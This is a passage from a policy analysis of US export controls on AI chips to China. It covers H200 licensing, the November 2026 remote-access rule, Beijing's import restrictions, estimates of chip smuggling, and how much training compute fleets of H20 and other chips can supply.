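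The bureau made a matching change to the supercomputer rule, so an application for H200s gets case-by-case review there too. Otherwise, a buyer might have obtained approval for each chip and still faced a likely refusal for the cluster. The United States can now approve a large training cluster of H200s in China under both rules. Officials could still refuse large orders or spread them among buyers, but the public text sets no size above which they must.

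The policy applies only to chips shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau. The presumption of refusal remains for shipments from other countries and for Chinese companies' sites abroad. Alibaba, one of the ten companies that received approval, could therefore get a licence more easily for an H200 in Hangzhou than for one in its data centre in Singapore. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to enter the United States before going to China. The US government charges a 25% tariff on them there, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

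### November 2026: remote access

Chinese companies could use chips without importing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 that supplying computing power over the internet was not an export, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy chips that Nvidia couldn't send to China and rent them to a Chinese developer.

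The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, largely ends this. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It is an interim final rule, so it applied immediately, and the bureau is taking comments on it.

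The law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), reports that "significant" means an aggregate TPP above 12,000,000. Dividing 12,000,000 by one chip's TPP gives the number of those chips a cluster can have before it crosses the threshold.

| Chip | TPP | Number that exceeds the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| MI325X | about 20,900 | about 574 |
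| Rubin | 140,000 | 86 |

One of Nvidia's racks with 72 Rubin chips stays below the threshold, and a second takes the total above it.

A cluster of 757 H100s, just under the limit, would take about five months to repeat DeepSeek-R1's training at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier. A run of 10²⁶ operations, 25 times as large, would take more than ten years. The threshold therefore allows experiments and modest models but would make the largest training runs impractical at a single site.

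The same cluster could run a substantial service. If it were built from H200s, it would have 94 complete eight-chip servers, each able to hold a copy of a model with 600 billion one-byte weights. A company with hundreds of millions of users would probably need more than that, so it would need a licence for inference too.

The text's summary states that the restrictions will make it harder for companies from countries of concern to use American chips to train advanced models, and does not mention inference. But the background section refers to computing power that can support "training or running" such models, and warns that either could help with weapons, cyberattacks or disinformation. The licence requirement makes no exception for running a model, so a Chinese company that wants to rent 1,000 H100s abroad to operate an existing chatbot needs the supplier or data centre to have a licence,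 just as it would for training a new model.

Counting chips by site could still have made the rule stricter for training in practice, because a company can run copies of a model at separate sites more easily than it can split a training run. The rule partly prevents this because, as Morrison Foerster explains, it adds together "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. A large chatbot service does much the same when it sends each request to whichever site has spare capacity. Sites that run entirely separate services might still be counted separately, which gives inference some advantage, but less than a simple count by building would have.

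The licence requirement exempts only one use, commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos that appear in a social media feed. The bureau's reason is that they "do not pose the same national security threat".

This is the clearest case of a US chip rule drawing a line by workload. The same chips, in the same building and for the same customer, may or may not need a licence depending on what they compute. But the line separates one kind of AI from another, and the bureau's reason for it applies as much to training a recommender as to running one. Someone also has to establish which kind of AI a customer is using. ByteDance, for example, runs one of the world's largest recommenders, for TikTok, and also develops leading language models. A data centre that rents it 2,000 H100s for recommendations would need a way to know that it hadn't started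 training a language model on them. The rule requires the centre to check ByteDance's ownership as part of its due diligence, but that wouldn't show what the chips were being used for.

The requirement also applies after a chip is sold. A data centre that starts with other customers needs a licence once it begins to supply Chinese companies above the threshold. Separately, the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient belongs to a US company and the exporter files reports.

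Finally, the bureau formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 but which was never enforced. Among other things, the rule would have controlled exports of the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It was the only US export rule with a threshold based on training compute. The remaining rules base their thresholds on the number of chips and their performance.

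### The position in December 2026

The November rule did not withdraw the January policy, so the bureau can still approve H200 sales to China. However, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had no current plans to resume. AsiaOne reported that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing had also been restricting H200 imports, so the halt does not by itself show that the US government had changed its position.

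Huang had resigned on 12 November after revelations about his personal conduct, and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. It is unclear whether the halt continued after his return. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports his argument on 2 December that licensed sales preserve American influence, but this does not establish that shipments have resumed. The next day, senators from both parties on the Senate Banking Committee asked him about smuggled chips and Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

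The remote-access rule is already affecting business in Southeast Asia. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four countries there that now need licences. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. But the rule applies only to chips that cross a border or change hands abroad, so a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from overseas, as Nanos and colleagues point out.

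Congress could close that gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 and which was still pending in early December. It would let the bureau require a licence for remote use, whether or not a chip is exported. China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026) reported that lawmakers who objected to Huang's return have also called for the Chip Security Act, a bill to stop legally exported chips from reaching China through other countries. Neither bill's main purpose is to distinguish training from inference.

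The bureau is accepting comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding sites together to be among the main issues. Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February, 90 days from the start of the rule, to obtain a licence.

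## Why sell inference chips to China, and does China want them?

By May 2026, the US government had approved the sale of almost 880,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips to Chinese companies. Few had reached mainland China by November, mainly because Beijing held them back. This weakens one of the two main arguments for selling, that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. It weakens the other argument, that a ban would provoke Beijing, less.

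### The risk of provoking Beijing

Leicht's warning about how Beijing would see a ban on inference chips is based on China's plans for AI. Its "AI+" programme to spread AI through the economy needs few of the chips used to train frontier models but a lot of inference capacity. The more the economy relies on AI, the harder it is to limit inference without also limiting growth. Leicht thinks China had come to accept the earlier controls, but after a ban on inference chips it might wonder whether Washington would next cut off chips for advanced factories, access to American models or electrical infrastructure.

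Leicht expects China to respond drastically to a ban because it is already doing about as much as it can to develop and spread AI, which leaves it few mild responses. The remaining options include sabotaging American AI projects, starting a state-run programme that would prompt an American one, withholding more critical materials, and moving sooner against Taiwan. Leicht doesn't predict which China would choose. The argument appeals most to people who think the United States is winning, since the leading country has the most to lose from an upheaval.

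Rhodium Group's account of spring 2025 gives some evidence of how Beijing reacts to chip controls. Washington restricted the H20 on the same day that it raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125%, so China's reaction to the chip ban can't be separated from its reaction to the tariffs. The Bureau of Industry and Security later warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips would violate US export controls. China responded by restricting licences for rare earth materials and magnets, which threatened production lines around the world. So China is willing to answer a chip measure by cutting off something else, as Leicht fears. But the Ascend warning targeted Huawei's business, whereas the H20 ban removed an American product that Beijing was already discouraging.

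It is also hard to help China's economy without helping its armed forces. According to ABC News, the approvals that a House committee disclosed in November covered chips for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon has linked all four to the Chinese military.

Leicht likes the idea of a compromise in which Chinese companies would rent H20s instead of buying them, but doubts it would satisfy Beijing, because someone abroad could cut off access at any moment. The November 2026 rule on remote access came close to cutting it off. If Leicht is right, the rule should alarm Beijing at least as much as the H20 ban did, but by early December it had been in force for only about two weeks. The day after it took effect, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that sales of older chips needed no further restrictions, which leaves open the kind of sale Leicht discusses.

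### Keeping Chinese developers on American technology

Trump administration officials have mostly defended the sales on commercial grounds. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said in 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack", meaning Nvidia's chips and the software that goes with them. Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a mature set of tools that Rhodium Group describes as far easier to deploy and maintain than CANN, Huawei's equivalent. As long as Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips, they keep writing software for CUDA, and Huawei gets fewer customers, less revenue and less help from outside engineers to improve CANN.

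Jensen Huang made much the same argument in remarks for House investigators on 1 December 2026. As EconoTimes reported, he said that restricting American suppliers could give Huawei a protected home market in which to build up its scale and its technical standards. He compared this to the loss of American leadership in 5G mobile networks. Nvidia obviously has a stake in the matter, and Huang valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion in 2025. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, takes the opposite view and said in July that the United States should not sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. (Anthropic has a stake too, since Chinese models compete with its own.)

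Leicht makes a more modest version of the dependence argument, in which China will eventually produce enough chips of its own whatever the United States sells, so any benefit from sales is temporary. Until then, Chinese companies would use the better American chips, which would delay when China has models, software and chips designed to work together. In exchange, China would get more inference capacity now. Leicht tends to think that capacity is not very valuable yet, which makes the trade look good. Someone who shares Mallaby's view that wide use of AI matters most should reject it.

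A fixed performance limit would not work for long under this strategy, because once Huawei's chips passed it, Nvidia would have nothing to sell that Chinese companies wanted. The sliding scale is meant to avoid this problem. Rhodium Group expects supporters of this approach to keep the controls that stop China from buying the best chipmaking equipment, because those controls hold back the factories that supply Huawei.

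Rhodium Group points out that the sliding scale gives Beijing a further reason to support Huawei. If American limits rise whenever Chinese chips improve, each improvement brings China a better domestic chip and access to a better American one. It would make sense for Chinese companies to both buy from Nvidia and invest in alternatives. Huawei is reportedly working on software that would let programs written for CUDA run on its chips. It did something similar with its phone operating system, which ran Android apps while developers wrote new ones, then dropped Android support in 2024.

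Inference chips probably create less dependence than training chips would. Developing models involves writing and rewriting a lot of code for specific hardware, so a company that only runs finished models has less to convert when it changes supplier. If so, selling China chips only for inference gives up some of the dependence Lutnick hoped for.

Leicht objects to the sales mainly because they could help Huawei abroad. The administration wants other countries to build their data centres with American chips, and Huawei can hardly compete for that business while it struggles to supply China. Each imported H20 could free a comparable Huawei chip for export. How much this matters depends on how close China is to meeting its own needs. If Chinese companies want several times as many chips as they can get, they will use the American chips in addition to Huawei's, and Huawei will have few left to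 export.

American buyers could also lose out, because an H200 for Alibaba uses factory capacity and high-bandwidth memory that could have gone into a chip for an American company. The certificate that the January 2026 rule requires from exporters covers delays to American orders. But manufacturers plan production many months ahead, so they may never offer that capacity to American buyers, which would be hard to detect from the order book.

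### What happened when Washington allowed the sales

Beijing was discouraging the use of American chips well before the H200 was on offer. In 2024 China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, issued energy-efficiency rules that technically barred H20 installations. In 2025, after Washington allowed H20 sales again, the Chinese government warned companies against using the chip, partly because officials suspected it contained hidden controls. It also banned Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 6000D.

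The H200 is a much better chip, and Chinese companies wanted it badly. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* reports that they had ordered roughly two million by January 2026. Chinese customs blocked the chips that month. TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026) reports that about two weeks later, Beijing allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000, and other companies joined a queue.

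Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that "very few" H200s had shipped to mainland China or Hong Kong despite US approvals (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Lutnick had said in May that the Chinese government was not letting companies buy the chips, because it wanted their investment to go to domestic industry.

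In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that the planning agency was deciding on each purchase separately and wanted companies to keep most of their licensed chips outside the mainland. Regulators directed companies to keep them in Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland's customs border. Engineers on the mainland can use the chips there remotely, so in principle a company gets the computing power without officially importing anything.

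AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by November. At up to 700 watts each, they would draw up to 420 megawatts, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers. Hong Kong doesn't have the electricity to run that many chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

| | Number of chips | Date |
|---|---|---|
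| Nvidia's and AMD's requests to the US government | over 3.4 million | by May 2026 |
| US approvals | 879,868 | by 11 May 2026 |
| Beijing's approvals for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent | over 400,000 | January 2026 |
| H200s in storage in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | November 2026 |
| Deliveries to each of several large internet companies | about 10,000 | by November 2026 |

The first two rows come from the House committee and include AMD's MI325X. In them, Washington approved only about a quarter of what the two companies asked to sell, so it was also limiting supply. But Beijing's limits were much tighter. Tencent and its subsidiaries had US approval for 150,000 chips, fifteen times what Tencent had received by August.

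Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, AsiaOne reported. That was about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. At $31,000 each, roughly the price of an H100 in 2025, $2.4 billion would buy about 77,000 chips. The estimated stock of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth more than $18 billion at that price. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of that stock as sales to China, or the estimate, which came from two unnamed sources, is too high.

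The stockpile is also relevant to the complaint about American supply. It contains about 85 million gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, as much as some 290,000 of Nvidia's current Rubin chips. Rubin uses a newer generation of memory, so a factory could not simply have made Rubin's memory instead. Still, the stockpiled memory is in a warehouse in Hong Kong, where neither American nor Chinese companies can use it.

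Nvidia then stopped shipping altogether, despite the approvals it still held.

### What the deliveries say about dependence

Chinese companies ordered American chips in huge numbers as soon as they could, as Lutnick and Huang had expected. But the two men were wrong to think that demand from companies would be enough to secure sales. Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. He has usually blamed American restrictions for Nvidia's losses there, but for much of 2026 Chinese restrictions limited its sales more.

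As supporters of sales could point out, Beijing probably would not bother to keep Nvidia out unless Nvidia's chips threatened Huawei, so unrestricted sales might well have slowed Huawei down. But Washington can't make Beijing accept unrestricted sales. Beijing can admit enough American chips to ease shortages at its leading companies and still reserve most of the market for Huawei. China then gets American chips where they are most useful without becoming much more dependent on them.

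Beijing has good reason to be careful, because Washington has changed its policy repeatedly since 2025 and senior members of Congress oppose the sales. In the transcript published by Hendrix, Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, said of advanced chips going to China that "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit. A Chinese company that built its business on American chips could lose its supply if either party got its way.

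### How many chips China can make, and how many it needs

Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. Rhodium Group reports that US officials expected Huawei to be able to make about 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while others projected 700,000 or more. They differ largely because Huawei had secretly obtained processors from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, through two little-known Chinese design firms. The higher figure includes that stock, so it overstates what Chinese factories could produce by themselves. By July 2025, Nvidia had shipped more than 3.6 million of its newest chips at the time.

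Huawei now has more trouble making enough chips for inference than making good ones. The Ascend 950DT, which Huawei scheduled for the end of 2026, should equal the H20 in memory bandwidth. Huawei says it will perform 1,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second, more than three times as many as the H20 and about half as many as the H200. If the chip performs as announced, it should match the H20 at generating answers and easily beat it at processing long prompts.

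Huawei needs high-bandwidth memory for such a chip but can't legally buy it from suppliers that the US controls cover. Chinese companies stockpiled it before the controls took hold, and Huawei says it will use memory of its own design in the 950 series. But stockpiles run out, and the memory is hard to make in volume, so Huawei could design a good inference chip and still be unable to supply more than a fraction of the market. Even so, Beijing drafted a plan in June for $295 billion of domestic AI data centres.

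Demand appears to far exceed supply. The 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell are five to seventeen times Huawei's estimated output for 2025. That overstates the need somewhat, because buyers who expect only part of an order tend to ask for more than they want. Prices are better evidence. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) found that by late October a mainland seller was quoting roughly three times the previous year's price for a server with eight H200s. A Chinese university's purchase that month listed H200s at 437,350 yuan (around $60,000) each, about twice what an H100 cost in 2025.

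None of this shows directly that China is short of inference capacity, because an H200 is equally useful for training. The best clue to what Beijing thought it lacked comes from July, when it was preparing to let some H200s in. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said it wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. If they are right, Beijing made its exception for training, which American policy is supposed to prevent, and expected domestic chips to handle more of its other computing.

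### What the chips are worth as an offer

An offer of H20s would therefore win few concessions from Beijing. The government discouraged the H20 in 2025, when Huawei's alternatives were weaker than they are now, and has since turned away most of the H200s available to it. Offering H200s would be more attractive, but largely because they are good for training, so the sales would add to the training capacity that the deal is meant to limit.

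Groq's LPU might be a better fit, because it would give China very fast decode without adding much to its ability to build models. Reported orders suggest that Chinese companies want it. Beijing might still refuse the chips, as it has refused others that Chinese companies wanted.

An offer of chips in exchange for a limit on training also loses value over time, because the limit would have to last for years, while a particular chip is worth having only until Huawei can make enough of something similar. Washington could promise better chips later, but the bargain would then depend on a promise that the next Congress might overturn. A written agreement with guaranteed deliveries would be worth more to China than licences that officials can revoke, but Beijing would still want its own chip industry.

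Whether China takes the chips matters less for Leicht's purposes. Permission to buy them is itself a sign that Washington isn't trying to hold back the Chinese economy, and the United States gives up little while China buys so few. But Beijing controls the timing, so it can keep the chips out when Huawei needs customers and let them in when Chinese companies are desperate for computing power.

Some Chinese companies will need to find computing capacity elsewhere when the grace period in the remote-access rule ends in February 2027. If Beijing then lets the H200s in Hong Kong into mainland China in large numbers, that will show that it values American chips more than its conduct in 2026 suggested.

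## Could China still train leading models under such a policy?

The Institute for Progress estimates that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had about 1.3 million H20s on order early in 2025. Working as one machine at 40% of peak speed, those chips could do 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the size of the largest publicly known training run, in about 75 days. A hundred thousand H20s would need 2.7 years to do the same run. How far the policy limits training therefore depends heavily on how many chips the United States sells.

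### The arithmetic of a large H20 fleet

An H20 can do at most 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 59 trillion at 40% utilisation (the share of peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic). At that rate, 1.3 million H20s would do 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and take 6.5 million seconds to do 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

That run produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, lists it as the largest known training run and finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend has continued, the largest runs of late 2026 take around 5 × 10²⁷ operations. The 1.3 million H20s would take just over two years to complete one.

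A run that long would make little sense because better chips and methods would appear before it finished. Epoch AI estimates the longest worthwhile run by weighing this progress against the gain from training longer. It suggests that developers who reach the limit could add chips or spread the work over more clusters.

The 40% is an assumption, and real runs vary a lot. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for more than 40%. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% on 128 H100s, while *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% on Nvidia's much newer B300s, or 18% once slow periods after restarts are included. Across that range, the 75-day run would take 54 to 167 days. None of these runs used H20s, which might reach a higher percentage than faster chips because their slow arithmetic gives data more time to arrive. Doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers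 would also shorten the run, since the H20 is twice as fast in that format.

However, no company would have had all 1.3 million chips. If three companies had split them equally, each would have needed more than seven months for the same training run. The Institute for Progress described the order as over six times the size of Colossus, xAI's Memphis cluster and then the world's largest, but that compares chip counts. In arithmetic speed, 1.3 million H20s equal about 195,000 H100s, or roughly one Colossus.

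A fleet of this size did reach China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts China's H20 imports before the April 2025 ban at almost $18 billion, or about 1.5 million chips at $12,000 each. But these chips are spread across many companies, which also need them to run chatbots.

The calculation also leaves out what it takes to keep so many slow chips working together:

- **Cost.** The H20s on order were worth about $16 billion. H100s with the same total speed would have cost around $6 billion at 2025 prices.
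- **Power.** Unofficial specifications give the H20 a maximum of 400 watts, so 1.3 million would draw up to 520 megawatts, before counting the rest of the servers and the cooling. H100s of equal total speed would draw about 136.
- **Failures.** A synchronized run usually has to stop when a chip fails and restart from the last saved copy. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 63 servers that holds three in reserve. In the same proportion, the H20 fleet would need about 7,700 spare servers. It would also have 6.7 times as many servers as an equally fast H100 cluster, and so 6.7 times as many failures if each server were equally reliable.
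- **Networking.** On a cluster of only 512 chips, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns, giving a job randomly scattered servers can make it two to three times slower because of congestion. Engineers can avoid this by placing the job carefully, but that gets harder as the cluster grows.

These problems add months and billions of dollars, which a large company with state support could probably bear.

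### Has anyone trained a large model on H20s?

The best-known suspected case is Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, a model released in November 2024 with 389 billion weights, of which it uses 52 billion for each token. Tencent disclosed fairly little about the hardware. According to its user instructions, which the software index Ecosyste.ms has copied, Tencent tested its training scripts on H20s. Adjusting all the model's weights takes at least 32 of these chips, and a lighter method that trains a small set of added weights takes eight. Both are fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model, which needs far less compute than pre-training. The instructions don't specify which chips Tencent used for pre-training. Tencent recommends running the model on 16 H800s or H20s, so it may well have had H800s too, which would have been better for pre-training.

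The Institute for Progress inferred that Tencent had probably trained Hunyuan-Large on a cluster large enough to breach the US supercomputer rule. It estimated that a legal cluster could hold at most about 2,700 H20s and would have needed four to nine months to train the model, probably closer to nine. DeepSeek had trained a model of similar size in less than two months. The institute acknowledges, however, that Tencent's instructions cover only fine-tuning.

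The 2,700 figure is also open to question because it relies on the H20's speed of 74 trillion operations a second in TF32, a format that rounds 32-bit numbers before multiplying them. With the ordinary 32-bit speed, the limit is about 4,550 chips, which could have trained the model in five months at 40% utilisation. That schedule is plausible, so the case for a breach is weaker than the Institute for Progress made it sound. The calculation still shows that a few thousand H20s are enough to train a model of that size.

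Evidence from other developers is no more direct. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), summarising a *Financial Times* report, says that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models on H20s in South-East Asia. Tom's Hardware's summary of the same report instead refers to "high-end Nvidia GPUs", which seems more likely because data centres there could buy better chips than the H20. The abstract of *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) says that Ant Group pre-trained Ling-Plus, a model with 290 billion weights, on "lower-performance devices", which it does not name. It reports a saving of about 20% in computing costs compared with high-performance hardware. If the devices included H20s, the premium for training on them was smaller in practice than list prices imply, possibly because smuggled H100s cost Chinese buyers much more than the list price.

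LongCat-2.0 is a clearer example of pre-training without Nvidia's best chips, because it used no Nvidia chips. The delivery company Meituan trained the 2026 model, which has 1.6 trillion weights, on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators, according to TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM*.

### Training across many sites

A limit on the size of each cluster would constrain training less if several sites could work on one model. The obstacle is communication, because the copies of a model normally combine their changes after every step. For a model with 70 billion two-byte weights, that means sending at least 140 gigabytes each time. If a step takes ten seconds, the link between two sites has to carry at least 14 gigabytes a second.

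In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published a way around this called DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps before the sites merge their changes. With 500 steps between merges, the link in the example needs to carry only 28 megabytes a second, which an ordinary office connection can handle. In the researchers' tests, training this way on eight groups of chips matched the quality of normal training, though the models were far smaller than today's.

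Public training runs over the internet remain small. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens, using up to 112 H100s on three continents. This took about 6 × 10²² operations. Covenant-72B, from early 2026, took nearly 5 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of Grok 4's total. But these projects relied on scattered chips and public connections. Google, which has its own fibre links, trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centres in 2023.

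A Chinese internet company would be closer to Google's position. Each of its sites would have to hold a complete copy of the model and the running totals used in training. For a model with 600 billion weights, at 16 bytes per weight, this would take the memory of at least 100 H20s, far fewer than the supercomputer limit. Merging work from hundreds of sites would probably reduce the model's quality somewhat, and nobody has publicly shown it at the scale of a leading model. With a few dozen sites, the difficulties seem solvable through engineering.

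### Training compute that arrives anyway

China also gets chips that the policy is meant to withhold. *Diversion and resale* estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. (An H100-equivalent is enough chips to match one H100's peak 8-bit speed.) The central figure is about a third of China's total AI compute. It is also three times the compute of all the H20s China had imported before the ban, which was roughly 220,000 H100-equivalents.

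Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. It added up alleged cases of diverted chips, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and assumed that authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of diverted chips. This gave 530,000. Separately, it multiplied the likely number of black-market dealers by their likely sales, which gave 700,000. The detection rate is the weakest assumption, since Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

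Earlier estimates are lower but overlap with this one. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modelled the dealers in much the same way as CNAS.

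Nanos and colleagues report a much higher figure in SemiAnalysis, with more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to as many as 1.5 million chips, at one kilowatt each. Many would be newer than the H100, and Epoch AI counts one of Nvidia's B200s as about 2.5 H100s, so the total could be several times Epoch AI's central estimate. The SemiAnalysis figure also covers most of an additional year compared with Epoch AI's.

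The public evidence for the higher figure is thinner. China records 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan records in server exports to China, largely because China counts where goods were made and Taiwan counts where it first sends them. Nanos and colleagues find that servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which suggests they are AI servers, and put the visible trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that is about 220,000 chips. The rest of the estimate depends on private data and on shipments by other routes. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Epoch AI's Juniewicz found a similar but smaller gap for 2024 and 2025, when China recorded $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia and Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion to China.

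Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI compute, but that much compute is a lot for China.

Some of these chips may be reaching leading developers. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, cites Chinese financing filings according to which Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the filings.

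Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad together make up almost half of China's AI compute. Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company that senators asked Huang about, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented many to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Nvidia's auditors at first couldn't find about 50,000 of them, though Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling. The November 2026 rule on remote access should reduce the rented share, but that may make smuggling more profitable.

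Chinese-made chips are the third source. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has Ascend chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. At 40% utilisation, the data centre could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in six months. It has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

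Huawei's training record is growing, though often in the later stages, which take less compute. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* describes work on at least 1,000 Ascend chips that began with a model DeepSeek had already pre-trained. DeepSeek's own use of Ascend chips for V4 is harder to interpret because Huawei did not specify the stage of training, as Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

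Forecasts of Huawei's output differ mainly because they assume different bottlenecks. SemiAnalysis calculated that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if they devoted all their advanced capacity to them. Epoch AI looks at memory and finds that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, falling to 11 times in 2028. Memory is the tighter limit, so the lower forecast seems more realistic for the next two years.

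### The quantities that matter

The table assumes 40% utilisation and that all the chips in a row work on a single run, which flatters the scattered ones.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | 5 × 10²⁶ operations (Grok 4) | 5 × 10²⁷ operations (trend for late 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H20s | 15,000 | 2.7 years | 27 years |
| H200s in mainland China by November 2026 (Grunewald) | 40,000 | 1 year | 10 years |
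| Huawei's Horinger site | 81,000 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.3 million H20s | 195,000 | 75 days | 2.1 years |
| Chips smuggled by the end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 660,000 | 22 days | 7 months |
| H200-class chips approved by Washington | about 880,000 | 17 days | 5.5 months |
| Colossus 2 | about 1.2 million | 13 days | 4 months |

Training a model in six months would take about 4,300 H20s for one like DeepSeek-R1, 540,000 for one like Grok 4, and 5.4 million for a run on the late-2026 trend. Selling a Chinese company tens of thousands of H20s would let it train useful models but not leading ones. Selling it half a million would let it repeat the largest known run of 2025. A few million would still leave it short of that trend, unless it also had many other chips.

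Chinese companies have other chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A six-month training run the size of Grok 4's would use 80,000 of them, or 4%, so withholding training chips no longer prevents one. A run of the size the trend projects for late 2026 would use 800,000, or 40% of the country's AI compute, and no single company is likely to control that much. Selling another 1.3 million H20s would raise the national total by about 10%. Delivering all the H200-class chips that Washington has approved would raise it by more than 40%, enough for one run of the late-2026 size.

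## How much of training is now inference?

In pre-training, a model learns from existing text, but in reinforcement learning (RL) it learns from text it generates, which requires inference. Much of the work in RL is decode, which H20s do well. An estimate that treats a whole training run as dense arithmetic, which H20s do slowly, therefore understates how useful they are for RL.

### One cycle of reinforcement learning

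Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at mathematics. The software sends a batch of problems to chips that run the current version of the model. The model usually attempts each problem several times, writing out its reasoning before each answer. Researchers call one attempt a rollout. *StreamRL* (Zhong, Zhang et al., 2025) uses 1,024 rollouts per cycle, each up to 20,000 tokens long.

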